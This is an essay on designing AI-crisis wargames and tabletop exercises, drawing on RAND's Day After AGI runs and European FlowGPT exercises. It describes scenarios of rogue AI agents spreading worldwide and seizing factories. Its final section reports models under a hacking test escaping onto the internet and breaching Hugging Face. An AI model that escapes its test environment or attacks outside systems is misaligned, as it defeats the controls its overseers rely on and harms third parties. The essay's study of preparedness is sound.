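Evaluating performance is the most demanding use of an exercise. It requires a written plan, a sponsor who has decided beforehand what would count as failure, and opponents who want to defeat the plan. The rules for working out results must also be trustworthy, which is difficult in exercises about AI because nobody has a tested model of what a lab gains by skipping its tests.

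One session can't do all of this well, because giving players the freedom to find new options makes it hard to compare two groups. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels tells sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. Another method is usually better for a sponsor who wants a numerical answer.

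RAND's exercises on crises caused by AI used a workable set of questions. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which issues players would struggle to understand, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) they would find missing. Each answer suggests something a government could do now.

Sponsors can also have unstated aims. In a 2020 forum on games and catastrophes in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, McGill University political scientist Rex Brynen used the word "gamewashing" for games meant to confirm what the leadership already believes. A designer can test for this by asking the sponsor to name an unwelcome result and say what would follow from it.

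### The players

Several contributors to the War Room forum argue that the wrong people usually play. McGrady points out that the 2004 hurricane game identified many of the problems Katrina would cause, but it was a game for planners, not leaders. Ken Gilliam, who directed strategic wargaming at the college, looked at who had played in two well-known pandemic games. He found that only one player in Event 201, held in October 2019, had a decision-making post in government, as a director at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Only one Clade X player, a member of Congress, was in the US government when Gilliam wrote in 2020. Gilliam wants the people who would make the real decisions, or their trusted advisers, to take part.

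Whether players need to be senior depends on the game's purpose. Green's students often reached the same decisions as real negotiators, so a game about how a dispute might end doesn't necessarily need ministers. But a game meant to change how a ministry behaves needs people who can change it. Even that may not be enough. McGrady helped run games meant to improve communication within and between two US health agencies, but the same failures returned with COVID-19.

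A short format makes it easier to recruit senior people, who have little time. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes how hard it is to get a general or a member of the National Security Council to spend one day on a game at a Washington research institute. Smith and colleagues kept their exercise to two hours and asked for no preparation, partly so that they could repeat it with different groups. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues recruited fifteen to twenty senior officials for each of their three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

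A player can take a role somewhat above their real job. Weuve and colleagues would accept a former ambassador as president in a game about NATO, but not a junior naval lieutenant. Players whose roles are too senior for them fall back on the work they know, so the lieutenant would soon be moving individual ships. Designers can compensate by giving such players a short list of options with the arguments for each, as a president's staff would.

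Exercises about AI need a wide mix of expertise because nobody knows which part of society AI will disrupt first. For a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) recruited 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists for ten exercises. However, experts don't guarantee a realistic game. Many designers believe that with enough experts they can loosen the rules without losing rigour. David Banks, who interviewed professional designers, writes on the page *wargaming research* that this belief is largely untested and that the choice of experts raises serious doubts about validity.

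Recruiting from one community is especially risky. People who work on AI safety may expect a powerful system to escape, defence officials may expect a rival state to be behind any attack, and a lab's staff may expect their own tests to work. Ten groups from one community could all reach the same conclusion because the players already believed it before the game. The designer should recruit from at least two communities that disagree about the main question, and ask every player beforehand what they expect to happen.

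The opposing side's roles are the hardest to fill. CSIS notes that Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to get than American generals, so Americans usually play those roles. Weuve and colleagues recommend preparing these players specially, because they can fall into "mirror imaging", assuming the opponent thinks as they do, or follow the opponent's published doctrine too rigidly.

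### The scenario

The scenario's date has to be far enough ahead for the technology to matter and near enough for players to know how their institutions would work. In a game set in 2045, an official could not know whether their ministry would still exist and would have to accept whatever the designers said about it. Because so many forecasts of AI progress have gone out of date, the scenario should describe what AI systems can do and treat the year as approximate. A scenario in which AI does most of a lab's research is still usable if that happens two years earlier than the scenario assumed.

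The scenario must also continue long enough for players to see the results of their choices. Organisers who run short of time often jump ahead to a later phase. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel objects that this means assuming many decisions the players never made, so the next turn starts from a story told by the umpires. Rubel would rather stop before the game has met all its objectives and start a later game where that one ended.

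An exercise should keep most features of its world fixed. *Wargaming AGI Development* proposes asking people who have thought hard about AI which six to eight dimensions matter most. These might include the number of labs, their secrecy and the quality of regulation. But players can't keep track of eight changing variables in an afternoon, and the teaching slides *Wargaming for Security Analysis* advise designers to focus on one or two dilemmas and cut the rest. The agency could hold the number of labs, their computing power and the law constant, and let only funding and testing change.

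The assumptions designers build into a game can shape how all of it plays out. The LessWrong post quotes an account of a military game in which student teams had $200 billion to spend on about 75 possible advantages. The designers had made the benefits of quantum computing so large that the American team spent a huge share of its money trying to get it, and failed. One reader of the post doubted that quantum computing would matter that much to military security. If the designers had shared that doubt, the team would presumably have spent the money elsewhere, and the war in the game would have gone differently.

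A good decision point has at least two defensible options and a player with the authority to choose between them. It should come early enough for the players to face the consequences during the game. The agency's game might open the morning after the first lab announces a shorter testing schedule, while the second lab is undecided. If it opened a month later, after three more labs had done the same, the players could do little except manage the aftermath.

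CSIS describes how designers undermine this choice by starting from the worst case. If China's leaders have already committed to war and mobilised, while American forces are in the wrong place and American politicians are divided, the players' decisions hardly matter, and "all roads lead to war". CSIS recommends several scenarios with different starting conditions. If the same choice works from both a calm start and a tense one, the sponsor has more reason to take it seriously.

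The designer then decides what each player knows. In the game that Smith and colleagues describe, players respond to a massive cyberattack without knowing who is behind it, and learn only in the next turn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Real ministers could easily lack the same information, so the players' confusion is worth studying.

Other gaps exist only because the game is badly run. Rubel describes umpires who tell commanders what share of their force they have lost but not why, although a real commander would find out the cause. In one large game, a single symbol on the electronic map sometimes stood for several enemy units. Nobody had told the players, and when they destroyed some of the units, the map did not change. The commanders stopped trusting the map altogether, so any findings about how they shared information would have reflected this fault in the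 game.

### Letting the players cause the tipping point

The designer can give each lab's player reasons to stop testing and reasons to continue, and leave the decision to them. If the facilitator announces in turn 2 that all five labs have stopped testing, the players learn nothing about how it happened and could not have prevented it.

Suppose a lab that keeps full testing loses $100 million of business a turn for every rival that has cut back. Its player estimates that cutting back would cost $150 million a turn in lost trust. While only one rival has cut back, keeping full testing is cheaper. Once two have, keeping it costs $200 million a turn, and the lab has reason to follow them. The lab's threshold for cutting back is therefore two rivals, although the rules don't specify that number. If the government player then offers $100 million a turn in contracts to labs that keep full testing,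 cutting back costs $250 million a turn and the threshold rises to three. An investor's ultimatum could lower it again.

Players given exact sums may solve them and forget about the lab. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer training game with his ship's radars off. He had noticed that the program switched from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns when missiles were incoming, so he waited for the switch, turned on his radars and fired. The agency could avoid this by describing the commercial pressures in words, or by changing the sums between runs.

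Some tipping points depend on facts no player could know, such as how much of AI research must be automated before progress speeds up sharply. The control team can write down a plausible range before play, draw a value from it at random and keep that value secret. Players then approach the threshold without knowing where it is, as real companies would.

In either case, the designer should find one believable series of choices that crosses the threshold and one that doesn't, because if every series crosses it, the tipping point is still scripted.

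### Checking the scenario for wishful thinking

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses stories to test policy proposals. Someone proposing a policy has to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and note where the story stops being plausible. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists the weaknesses this exposes, and a game designer can check a scenario and the players' briefings for the same ones.

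One problem is unexplained optimism, often involving an actor that ignores its own incentives. The group suggests asking whether the world is in equilibrium, where every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A scenario that opens with a treaty to slow down AI fails this test if the countries were racing the day before and nobody is looking for a way out of the treaty.

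A reader of the post objected that leaders sometimes act from pride or whim, and that a public insult could change a country's AI policy without changing its interests. The AI Futures Project allows for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, but wants the scenario to explain why. A designer can accept both points by writing a president's pride into that player's briefing, so that the other players can try to exploit it.

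Repeatedly asking what happens next exposes other weaknesses in a strategy. Many strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the post quotes the writer Gwern asking what the winner would do with a year's lead. The winner could sabotage its rival's programme, sell the rival the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, with very different results. A player who announces victory in the race should therefore have to play the following year. A player who proposes "democratic" development of AGI should have to say who votes and on what.

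The AI Futures Project also warns against bad analogies. A government might offer retraining to workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done with earlier technologies, but AGI could do the new jobs too. A proposal can also miss the main problem. In the group's example, a lab must decide whether to keep using a system it doesn't trust while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law making AI developers liable for damage would not resolve that dilemma, though the group accepts that it could help as part of a larger package.

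Playing the game is one of these tests. The AI Futures Project values its tabletop exercise because each participant follows their role's incentives, so the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. That holds only if the players understand those incentives. A well-written scenario can also make its author too confident, which is another reason to write more than one.

### Unlikely catastrophes

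A game about a catastrophe assumes that the catastrophe happens, so it can't show how likely the catastrophe is. If ten groups of ministers play a game about an AI-made virus, the virus appears in all ten games because the designers put it there. The game can help ministers judge what a response would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

Let *C* be the cost of preparing, *L* the loss if the event happens without preparation, *r* the share of that loss preparation would prevent, and *p* the probability of the event. Preparing is worth it when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). If preparation costs 2 and would cut a loss of 1,000 by 30%, it saves 300 when the event occurs, so the break-even probability is 2 ÷ 300, or about 0.67%.

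The break-even probability can settle a decision even when experts disagree. The minister could not choose between estimates of 1% and 20%, but both are above 0.67%, so the minister should prepare in either case. Suppose the officials then play the game and spend two turns arguing about who may order a data centre to shut down. By the time they agree, most of the damage is done, and the designers lower *r* from 30% to 10%. The break-even probability rises to 2%, which falls between the two estimates, so the experts' disagreement matters again. The minister might do best to settle who has the authority, which costs very little, and then repeat the game.

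The cost and the probability in this calculation must cover the same period. If the cost is ten years of spending, the probability should be the chance of the event in those ten years. The calculation understates the value of preparation that also helps in other emergencies. A government may also reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a loss it could not recover from.

The forecasters should give their probabilities before anyone plays. People tend to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, as AI Futures Project notes about detailed scenarios, and playing through a fight against a rogue AI makes such an event very easy to imagine.

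Stephen Downes-Martin, a research fellow at the US Naval War College, told War Room that some extreme events are not worth gaming because they are so catastrophic that planning a response is pointless. His example is a collision with a large comet, which is extremely unlikely and would be devastating. He would game hurricanes, pandemics and major wars, which happen often enough to create political pressure to deal with them.

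Jim Lacey of Marine Corps University argued in the same forum that games are more necessary when crises are rare. Napoleon commanded in more than sixty major battles, but most leaders face at most one national crisis and have retired or died before the next. Lacey thinks that if the US National Security Council had gamed a pandemic every year since the SARS outbreak, it would have learned that it could not make sensible decisions without knowing how many people were infected, and would have made testing kits a priority. This only partly answers Downes-Martin, because his list also includes a pandemic.

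His argument is strong when no response would reduce the loss. In the formula for the break-even probability, *r* is then zero, so no probability is high enough to justify preparing. But when the loss is enormous and something can be done, a tiny probability isn't by itself a sufficient reason not to prepare. NASA holds exercises on asteroid impacts, for example, because a spacecraft could deflect some asteroids with years of warning.

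Limiting exercises to events that happen often would also exclude most AI catastrophes, which have not happened yet. Smith and colleagues give a reason to game them anyway. They expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for them all in advance.

Downes-Martin is more persuasive about why officials don't prepare. An official who plans only as far as the next election or budget bears the burden of preparing now and may have left office before the benefits arrive. He suggests first running a game for the official's trusted staff, in which the opponents are the people who could punish the official for a poor response. For an AI crisis, these might be a parliamentary committee, the newspapers and the families of victims. Staff who have played this game may persuade their boss to take the subject seriously.

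### Working backwards from a bad outcome

When the catastrophe leaves nothing useful to decide, the designer can look for an earlier decision by backcasting. This means starting from an outcome and repeatedly asking what must have happened just before it, until reaching a point where somebody has a real choice.

For the agency, the bad outcome might be that all five labs have abandoned full testing. Just before that, the second lab gave in because its largest investor threatened to leave. The investor could make that threat because the lab had accepted funding tied to a release date, which it did because no other money was available that month. The useful decision point is the funding deal, so a game could open there, with a government player who can offer a loan.

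The AI Futures Project did something similar while writing a scenario about how the US government should act. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had AI better than the best human programmers. A robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and much of it did not exist. The writers went back and added a crash programme to build it, and the group reports that this also changed which policies it considers urgent today.

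People may choose a path even when they know it can end badly. *Wargaming AGI Development* quotes an account of a course on the Peloponnesian War in which four of five student teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, although all of them knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. They wanted a second source of wheat in case Persia cut off the first. A designer working backwards from a bad outcome should look for equally good reasons for the choices that lead to it. If a lab in the scenario stops testing only because its managers are foolish, the players will avoid the mistake.

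A backward chain can also look more inevitable than it is. It helps to find a second route to the same outcome, perhaps one in which the labs stop testing because their best testers have all left. A measure that blocks both routes is a better subject for the game than one that blocks only the first.

### Pilot runs and common faults

A first pilot can take an hour, with colleagues playing the main roles. The designer should time how long they take to understand the scenario, and ask one of them to win by any means the rules allow. A second pilot needs people who resemble the real players and had no part in the design, because colleagues fill gaps in the briefing without noticing. If every pilot group makes the same choice within minutes, the dilemma is too easy or the briefing reveals the answer.

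The pilot should test the note-taking too. Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately.

The table draws mainly on failures that Weuve and colleagues collected from their own experience as designers. They did not count how often these failures occur, so the list is a checklist and does not rank them.

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Repair |
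|---|---|---|
| The sponsor has fixed the outcome | A side that plays to win breaks the game | Agree beforehand to accept an unwelcome result |
| The event is only a discussion | The report records what people said, but no events that their choices caused | Add rulings on players' actions, or stop calling it a game |
| A goal has unstated limits | A team defeats its target by starting a much larger war | Write the limits into the briefing |
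| The scenario is too large | Players are still asking for explanations when a decision is due | Cut it to one or two dilemmas |
| Players feel that their choices don't matter | They make mischief or drop out of their roles | Explain why actions succeed or fail |
| Observers inhibit the players | People defend their department's official position | Remove the observers and promise not to attribute remarks |
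| Umpires improvise without keeping notes | Nobody can say later why an action failed | Record each ruling with its reason |
| A model contains an outdated assumption | Experts keep objecting to the same result | Trace the result back to the assumption |

Organisers can easily mistake the last of these signs for bad temper. Rubel recalls a large game for military students in which the commanders of the American side's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The umpires investigated and found that the RAND computer model they were using gave those aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. That rule was written before pilots had night-vision goggles and infrared imaging, and nobody had corrected it in any later update.

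## Rehearsing a government's response to an AI crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players rehearse the meeting a government would hold just after an AI crisis breaks. In October 2025 Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

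This method was in use long before it was applied to AI. RAND first used "The Day After" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how, in the 1990s, it led senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an imagined information warfare crisis, meaning attacks on the networks and data that a country depends on.

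### How a Day After exercise runs

Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the department heads who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. A player acting as treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests but may depart from them, and doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, alliances and the weak points in computer networks are the same as today unless the scenario changes them.

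Turn 1 opens with a subject expert briefing the group on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis, and answering questions. The facilitator then asks what the government should be trying to achieve, which of the options prepared by the players' staffs would help, and what other effects those options might have. The group must recommend a course of action to the president.

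In turn 2, the expert returns with an update. The crisis has usually worsened, though sometimes it has only moved in an unexpected direction. The group discusses its options again, and at the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendations. Some groups also backcast, working out what the government could have done beforehand.

RAND writes the update in advance and nobody adjudicates the players' recommendations, so a group that wanted to shut down half the country's data centres gets the same turn 2 as a group that wanted to wait. This makes the event a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame, and the exercise can't show whether a recommendation would have worked. But every group faces nearly the same problem, which makes their discussions easier to compare.

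A notetaker records what the players say. RAND analysts who watched the session then sort the notes into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Suppose the energy secretary refuses to disconnect any power stations without knowing which ones run the infected software. The key issue is which stations are vulnerable. The missing capability is a way to find out within hours, and the missing playbook is a plan for disconnecting those stations without cutting off hospitals. The analysts also record needs that the players only implied. This identifies more needs, but an analyst who already favors a particular remedy could read it into the notes.

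### The Robot Insurgency runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. At the start of turn 1, an attack on computer-controlled machinery has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones and robots, along with the control systems for water and power. Other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible, but they must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

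Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

The four groups were quite different from one another.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
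| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and eleven of them were in the fourth run. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. If the fourth group behaved differently from the third, the reason could be its greater experience in government or the revised text. Behaviour common to all four groups is a safer basis for conclusions, though four runs are too few to show how often another group would do the same.

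All four groups spent turn 1 discussing attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an attack. Their preferred response depended on who was responsible, and the responses were hard to combine because one meant mobilising against China and another meant asking for its close cooperation. If China had launched the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If it was a rogue AI, players wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

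Players also worried about further attacks, and when they didn't know whether any were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and accepted more disruption to prevent them. Uncertainty about the attacker had the opposite effect in separate wargames about destructive cyberattacks, part of CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. CSIS reports that the less sure those players were that a government was behind an attack, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. One said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

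A government that doesn't know who is responsible for an attack can look for actions that make sense whoever it was. The Robot Insurgency players called these no-regret options. Their examples included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

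### Responding before anyone knows the attacker

The table uses invented numbers to show the appeal and drawbacks of such options. Each entry gives the total loss, in arbitrary units, from a response if the cause at the top of the column is the true one. The regret, in brackets, is that loss minus the smallest loss in the same column.

| Response | A state | Terrorists | An uncontrolled AI | Worst regret |
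|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the suspected state | 20 (0) | 70 (45) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Build a broad coalition | 80 (60) | 25 (0) | 30 (0) | 60 |
| Harden systems first | 50 (30) | 40 (15) | 55 (25) | 30 |

If a state is responsible, a government that confronts it loses 20, the smallest possible loss, so its regret is 0. If it built a coalition instead, it would lose 80, and its regret would be the extra 60. Hardening is never the best response to a known attacker, but its worst regret is 30, compared with 60 for building a coalition and 70 for confrontation. A government that most wants to avoid a large mistake would therefore harden first.

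A government with some idea of the probabilities can compare average losses instead. Let *p* be the probability that a state is responsible, and suppose that terrorists and an uncontrolled AI are equally likely otherwise. The average losses are:

- confrontation: 20*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 − 65*p*
- coalition: 80*p* + 27.5(1 − *p*) = 27.5 + 52.5*p*
- hardening: 50*p* + 47.5(1 − *p*) = 47.5 + 2.5*p*

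The coalition and hardening are equally good when 50*p* = 20, or *p* = 40%. Hardening and confrontation are equally good when 67.5*p* = 37.5, or *p* is about 56%. The coalition is therefore best below 40%, hardening between 40% and 56%, and confrontation above 56%. If the intelligence agencies raised their estimate of *p* from 38% to 58% overnight, the best response would switch from recruiting China as a partner to treating it as the enemy.

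With the same numbers and *p* = 50%, hardening is the best choice without attribution and loses 48.75 on average. If the government knew who the attacker was, it would pick the best response each time and lose 23.75 on average. Reliable attribution therefore reduces the average loss by 25 units, and waiting for it makes sense if the delay adds less than that. Mistaken attribution can be worse than none, because confronting a state over something an uncontrolled AI did loses 100.

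Hardening has the lowest average loss in the middle range of *p* only by a narrow margin. If each of its losses were 5 higher, it would no longer have the lowest average loss at any value of *p*, although its worst regret would still be the smallest, at 35. An official who recommends hardening should know whether the reason is a low average loss or the avoidance of a disaster, since the two criteria can favor different choices. The table treats the three responses as alternatives, but a real government could start hardening its systems on the first day and choose between a coalition and a confrontation once it knew more.

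The columns also divide cases too neatly. A state might build an AI agent and lose control of it, which would make the state the owner but not quite the attacker. Players noticed this problem and asked for ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

### What else the players asked for

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, including some companies abroad. Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into the machines, in case the attackers had compromised the software. Two groups worried about how such switches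 would affect security and civil rights.

Once players knew in turn 2 that they were facing a rogue AI, all four groups tried to attack it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and whether anyone could communicate with it. All the groups wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis, and to have ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the chaos.

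Two groups discussed the public at length but could not agree on what to tell people to do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The number of groups that raised a point is a poor guide to its importance. In turn 2, all four groups made plans that relied on large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. Only one group noticed that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need, and it asked for a separate, trusted means of communication. If it was right, the other three groups could not have carried out their plans.

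Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some of these gaps filled, for example by letting players attribute the attack quickly. That would be a better test than collecting another wish list from players. If a group with fast attribution still spent most of turn 1 arguing, the government's problem would be something other than slow attribution.

A budget would also help, because players in these exercises can ask for better forensics, backup systems for banks and hospitals, and a hotline to Beijing without giving anything up. An organiser could allot each group ten units of money, price every capability, and record what the players buy first.

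### Other crises in the series

Players in the Robot Insurgency scenario disagreed because they didn't know who had attacked, while players in the Two Moonshots scenario knew who was acting but disagreed about what the technology would do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of the second scenario. In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for the government's direct support.

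Players who accepted the same intelligence report could give the president opposite advice, depending on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, since the company claiming to have built AGI was also the one asking for help.

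Two Moonshots starts from the premise that the United States and China are in a race. Experts on AGI panels held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating the competition as a simple race, pointing out that China currently puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries. Players might argue much less about who comes first in a version with no Chinese moonshot.

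*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated. The virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict the AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress.

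The players' highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks. This comes close to a true no-regret option, because a government benefits from detecting a new virus a week sooner whether it came from a laboratory, an AI model or an animal. Monitoring who is acquiring AI-designed weapons, which they also wanted, would do far less against a natural outbreak.

The largest and most recent set of games is in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 26 games about economic crisis, business and civil society, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. This is some evidence that people from government, business and civil society would doubt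 the same safety nets, though the games can't show how quickly the job losses would happen.

Girven also lists Cyber Surprise as a scenario in the series. Unlike Two Moonshots, the scenarios about cyberattacks and viruses begin with harm already under way, so participants have less time to work out what the technology is before deciding what to do about it.

### European officials and FlowGPT

In 2026 RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir and colleagues had senior officials play cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

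The state's investment made the first turn harder. Acting against the developer would damage a strategic asset and amount to admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the company's account of the model's risks.

In turn 1 the government could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict access. In turn 2 a rival model appeared with the same capabilities, few safety restrictions and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Restricting access to FlowGPT no longer stopped the attacks, because criminals could switch to the rival. Protecting hospitals and power companies still worked, whichever model the criminals used. A planner can check any policy proposed in turn 1 by asking how much of its benefit would remain if an equally capable open-weight model came out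 the next day.

Officials in these exercises spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They wanted escalation thresholds, which are criteria agreed in advance for when an AI incident becomes a crisis. For example, a government might decide that its crisis committee will meet within two hours if AI-enabled attacks disable three hospitals in one day.

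The right threshold depends on the action it triggers. Suppose an emergency meeting costs 1 unit and saves 50 if the crisis is real. The meeting is worth calling when the chance of a real crisis is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If withdrawing a model from the market costs 20 units and also saves 50, the government should wait until the chance is above 40%. With a single threshold for both, the government would call meetings too late or withdraw models too soon.

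Attackers can also learn where a threshold lies. A gang that disabled one hospital a week would never trip the three-hospital rule, though it would do more damage over two months than the attack the rule was written for. A second trigger that counts incidents over a longer period would catch it. An official should also be authorized to call the meeting when no trigger has been met, since the triggers will not cover every kind of attack.

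The officials also found that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. They wanted to use public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. They disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries. International negotiations took too long to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted agreements that countries could activate quickly.

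### Findings that came from the script

Attribution dominated Robot Insurgency, but it isn't among the main issues that Shamir and colleagues report. The American players argued about who the attacker was because RAND had withheld that information, whereas the European officials knew from the start that criminals were behind the attacks. The more useful result from Robot Insurgency is how incompatible the players found the possible responses. The script doesn't account for that result, which the players reached through their own knowledge of how China and the United States deal with each other.

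The scenario similarly explains the demand for a back channel to China, since a rogue AI that spreads worldwide leaves almost no alternative to working with other countries. In Two Moonshots, where China appears as a competitor, some players preferred to counter its progress. A sponsor could conclude from the rogue AI account alone that American officials favour cooperation, or from Two Moonshots alone that they are divided.

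Players wanted some of the same things in different scenarios. They wanted the government to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the company that built them, whether the problem was a rogue agent, a claim of AGI or a misused national model. They also wanted working relationships with AI companies before a crisis began. In both the American and the European cyber exercises, they wanted to know which infrastructure was most exposed and how to protect it. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend much the same, including more government expertise in AI and more resilient infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists reports that its panels agreed strongly on "no-regrets" actions to improve preparedness.

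This agreement is some evidence for the findings, but less than one might expect from the number of reports, because Hodgson and colleagues also work at RAND and the Day After format directs attention to what is missing. After two hours of a worsening crisis, a group looking for useful capabilities and playbooks is unlikely to conclude that the government already has enough of both. The recurring findings are more convincing when they are specific. Any group might ask for better cyberdefence, but it takes some thought to see that a government would be relying on a company it had funded to report that company's own failures.

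Lawson (2026) raises a broader objection to starting on the day after. *The Day After 2* responds to a news report that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expect within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that people in US cyber policy have spent thirty years telling this story, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. News media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

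Lawson criticizes the companies, but his argument also applies to RAND's exercises, since a scripted catastrophe is no reason to expect a real one. The point about panic is more troubling, because in turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, the players who discussed the public concentrated on preventing panic, and no one was playing the public. They could plan for two hours on the assumption that the public would panic, without anyone to contradict them. A few players in the roles of a mayor, a hospital manager and a union leader would at least make the committee defend that assumption.

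The objection is weaker against rehearsal itself, because a government can practise deciding who may disconnect a power station without believing it will have to make that decision next year.

### After the exercises

Governments have since adopted some of what the players asked for. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. On 6 March 2026, the White House published a cyber strategy that promises to adopt AI agents for defending networks and disrupting adversaries, according to Kraprayoon and Ee in *When AI runs the operations*. Many other people had also recommended this, so the strategy is only weak evidence that the exercises influenced policy.

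A US Army exercise had a more direct result. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that 14 technology executives discussed how they would handle a hypothetical conflict, and that the Army then planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested by the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units. The Army had set money aside before the exercise. A sponsor who does this can act on a good idea within weeks instead of waiting for the next budget, by which time the players' urgency may have faded.

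Governments are also helping to run exercises. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day event in spring 2025 that led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The G7 is planning exercises for the financial sector. Adopting agreed escalation thresholds is harder than adopting software or holding another exercise, because the thresholds commit a minister in advance to treating an incident as a crisis.

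Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and no AI took over the world's factories in those months. This doesn't discredit the exercise, because Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction. An incident in July 2026 did resemble a small part of the scenario. OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a test of their hacking abilities had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities to complete the task the test had set them.

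In the July incident, as in the scenario, AI models attacked an outside system that no person had told them to attack. But the models had a known developer and an understandable goal, and the developer reported the incident. Players in Robot Insurgency had none of these advantages. The incident gives governments a reason to prepare first for a smaller problem, in which a company knows what its models have done and officials need to hear about it quickly.

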